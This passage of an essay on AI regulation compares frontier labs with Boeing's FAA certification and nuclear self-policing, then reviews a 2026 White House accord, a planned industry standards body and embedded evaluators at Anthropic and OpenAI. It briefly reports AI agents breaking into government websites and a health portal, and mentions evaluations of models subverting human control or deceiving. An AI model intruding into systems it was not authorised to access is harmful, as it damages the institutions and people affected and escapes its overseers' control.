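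The events of June 2026 are evidence against this pessimism. The government took the two best models of Anthropic, one of the three leading labs, off the market for 19 days. But Anthropic could still sell its older models, and officials were acting on a security concern rather than punishing neglected safety work. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that informal negotiations ended the restrictions. It cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

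A regulator can also choose penalties that don't cut off customers. It could hold back the firm's next model while leaving the current ones on sale, limit the number of new customers, or require the firm to replace its managers. Firms are more likely to believe the regulator will impose these penalties because they harm the public less.

Regulatory capture can also start without bribery, through the regulator's ordinary dependence on the firm. The regulator needs the firm's engineers to explain the technology, the regulator's staff may hope to work at the firm, and both sides would look bad if the regulator admitted that it had approved something dangerous.

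### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the most troubling example for anyone who expects to regulate a licensed oligopoly. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and Boeing can't deliver one to an American airline until the FAA certifies the design. In 2009 the FAA began letting Boeing choose which of its own employees would do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf.

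The FAA had good reasons to delegate this work to Boeing employees. A few dozen officials oversaw about 1,500 of them, and the agency could not have hired enough engineers to do the work itself. Flying in the United States had also become very safe while the FAA was delegating more of the work.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

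The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without pilot input. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development and let it act on a single sensor's reading. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

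Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model. It was also in a hurry because Airbus had started selling a more efficient rival first, so even two protected firms ended up in a race. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

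A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA, which had the closest relationship with Boeing, grounded it two days after China did and was among the last major regulators to do so.

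Delegation may not be entirely to blame. Boeing withheld information, so FAA engineers might have missed the danger even if they had done every check themselves. The House committee's evidence suggests the narrower lesson that a developer's employees, whose careers depend on it, are poorly placed to report what it wants to hide.

The penalties were mild for a company of Boeing's size. It settled a criminal charge in 2021 for $2.5 billion, but only $244 million was a fine and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. Losing the right to sell its product during the 20-month grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than the prosecution did. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority in 2022, for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted.

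The FAA became tougher after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. It limited production to 38 aircraft a month and kept that limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42. The country could tolerate this penalty because airlines kept flying the aircraft they had. Boeing, meanwhile, could earn more only by satisfying the regulator. An AI regulator would impose a similar penalty if it held back a developer's next model.

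### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry gives more reason for optimism. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that US nuclear operators policed one another after Three Mile Island because they believed another serious accident, at anyone's plant, could close them all. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant, usually for about two weeks. Once a year its president showed the grades to the companies' assembled chief executives, none of whom wanted to be at the bottom. The companies'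 mutual insurer also required them to belong to INPO and took its grades into account when setting premiums.

The industry's record then improved. A typical reactor had more than seven emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) explains only part of the improvement at US nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also introduced many new rules, operators gained experience, and simulators improved training. Some of the later improvement came after utilities sold reactors to owners that lost money whenever a plant stopped. Every operator joined INPO at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

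INPO also needed the threat of government action. It criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant. INPO then told the owner's directors that their management was failing, and the company's two top executives left. Rees reports that people in the industry thought of the NRC as the gorilla in the closet, because INPO could threaten to involve it.

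The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was sometimes lenient. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection for several weeks. When workers did inspect the reactor, they found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through its steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to wait. Inspections by the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had not found the hole either.

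The operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the *Price–Anderson Act*, the owner of a reactor buys $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, every owner of the roughly 95 American reactors pays up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With surcharges for legal costs, the scheme covers about $16 billion. Above that, Congress would decide who pays, so the Act also protects the industry from the full cost of a disaster.

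An accident that did $10 billion in damage would leave $9.5 billion to divide among 95 reactors, or $100 million each. The owner at fault would pay no more per reactor than the others, which weakens its reason to be careful, although it would also lose an expensive plant. But the other owners would together pay more than $9 billion, which gives them a good reason to keep sending inspectors. Operators have never had to pay these shared charges. The Act's effect is difficult to separate from INPO's, or from that of the general fear of another accident.

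With three AI developers, the shares would be much larger. A $60 billion accident would cost each of them $20 billion, so the developer at fault would still pay a third and the other two would have a strong reason to monitor it. The scheme could also bankrupt all three at once, a serious problem if hospitals and the government depended on them.

The biggest difference is that nuclear operators in the 1980s barely competed with one another. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run its pumps. OpenAI would not want Anthropic's engineers looking through its training methods for two weeks, so the inspectors would have to come from outside its competitors. AI developers may also be less afraid of one another's accidents, since the attack on Hugging Face did not stop Anthropic from completing the largest share sale on record four months later.

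### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump that he called "morally binding". According to Duball, the companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking, hire independent evaluators, and have a board committee review reports on the company's controls. The White House did not announce a way to enforce these commitments.

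*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises the accord for sending the auditors' reports to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives them or can impose sanctions. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but didn't say what they would be.

The week's news made that gap look serious. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents entered websites belonging to the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that OpenAI didn't notice until Transluce, an independent research lab, found the intrusions. OpenAI learned in August that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off the incident list it published with its own reporting rules. According to the New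 York Times, OpenAI staff warned months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring new models properly during tests, and managers replied that the tests had to keep up with the release schedule.

The accord's defenders don't claim that it is enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Trump argued that these models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. That is true, but people said the same about aircraft. With Congress unable to agree on a law, the realistic alternative in September may have been no agreement at all.

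The accord may have had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI referred to it when they announced outside evaluators that autumn. But Amodei and Altman had each promised such evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, so the companies may have intended to do this anyway.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

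In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the planned authority would write rules for pre-release tests, decide how companies should report safety incidents, and accredit the auditors who check them. Nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed it, and the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

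Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July. He wants the industry to provide most of the money because the body would need "world-class technical talent" and enough computing power for large-scale tests (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). This is a fair point, since the FAA had a few dozen people watching Boeing, and a government agency overseeing AI would find it even harder to hire people who can earn millions at an AI lab.

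But FINRA has government backing that the planned authority lacks. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that it enforces federal securities laws as well as the industry's own standards, and that the SEC oversees and approves its work. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts self-regulation as a small part of a wider system but not as a replacement for one, a view that INPO's experience at Peach Bottom supports.

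The number of members also affects enforcement. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without disrupting the market. The Standards Authority would depend on three founding members for its money and credibility, and any of them could leave.

Competitors have the opposite worry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. 李 reports a similar concern that the authority could make it harder for new companies, especially open-weight developers, to enter the market. The organisers don't expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round of assessments. This lowers the barrier to entry for now but leaves those models unchecked.

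The authority would have little power over its founders, because they can leave, but it could still act as a cartel. Its standards could shut out other companies if insurers, large customers or a future licensing law required its certificate. The founders would then have written the entry rules for their own market, much as Stigler predicted.

Some states go further. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon designate and oversee the organisations that check AI risks. California's approach at least lets someone other than the developers decide who counts as an auditor.

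### Evaluators inside the labs

The most concrete change so far is that two of the leading labs now have embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators can see that evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require redactions of certain sensitive ones.

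OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The published terms for two of them, from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, show how much the details matter:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
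| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for this work, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part. Transluce can raise disputes with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

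Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Employees matter because they know which questions an outsider has forgotten to ask; at Boeing, for example, they were the ones who knew about the simulator test.

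OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also lets assessors ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because OpenAI chose to do it and the four organisations are credible. He is more doubtful about the interpretability company Goodfire, because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to him a lot like contract work.

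METR's experience at Anthropic shows what evaluators can add and where they are limited. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

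METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without outside access, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring wording.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had heavily redacted its companion study of the company's research speed, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Such disclosures make it much harder for a company to hide a bad result without anyone noticing. But a reader who disagrees with METR still can't check its reasoning, and has to decide how far to trust it.

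*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the AI company employees working beside them to eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until Enron collapsed.

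METR is better funded than this comparison might suggest. In August it announced around $71 million in commitments raised over six months. Karpf puts entry-level pay at Anthropic at about $400,000. At that rate, the money would pay 100 people for about 21 months, with nothing left for computing. METR's reviews have also been blunter than one would expect from a captured auditor. In October it called one of Anthropic's arguments far from adequate, and Anthropic retained METR afterwards.

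Karpf's stronger point is that embedded evaluators have no legal authority. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there, and a bank that ignores them risks heavy fines. METR can publicly report a problem at Anthropic but can't order the company to fix it.

A licence could close much of this gap without a cap on the number of developers. It could require developers to give evaluators access, let the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy, and protect employees who speak to them. The regulator could also receive every report unredacted, so developers could no longer withhold evidence from the only people able to act on it. Developers could still keep their training methods from competitors.
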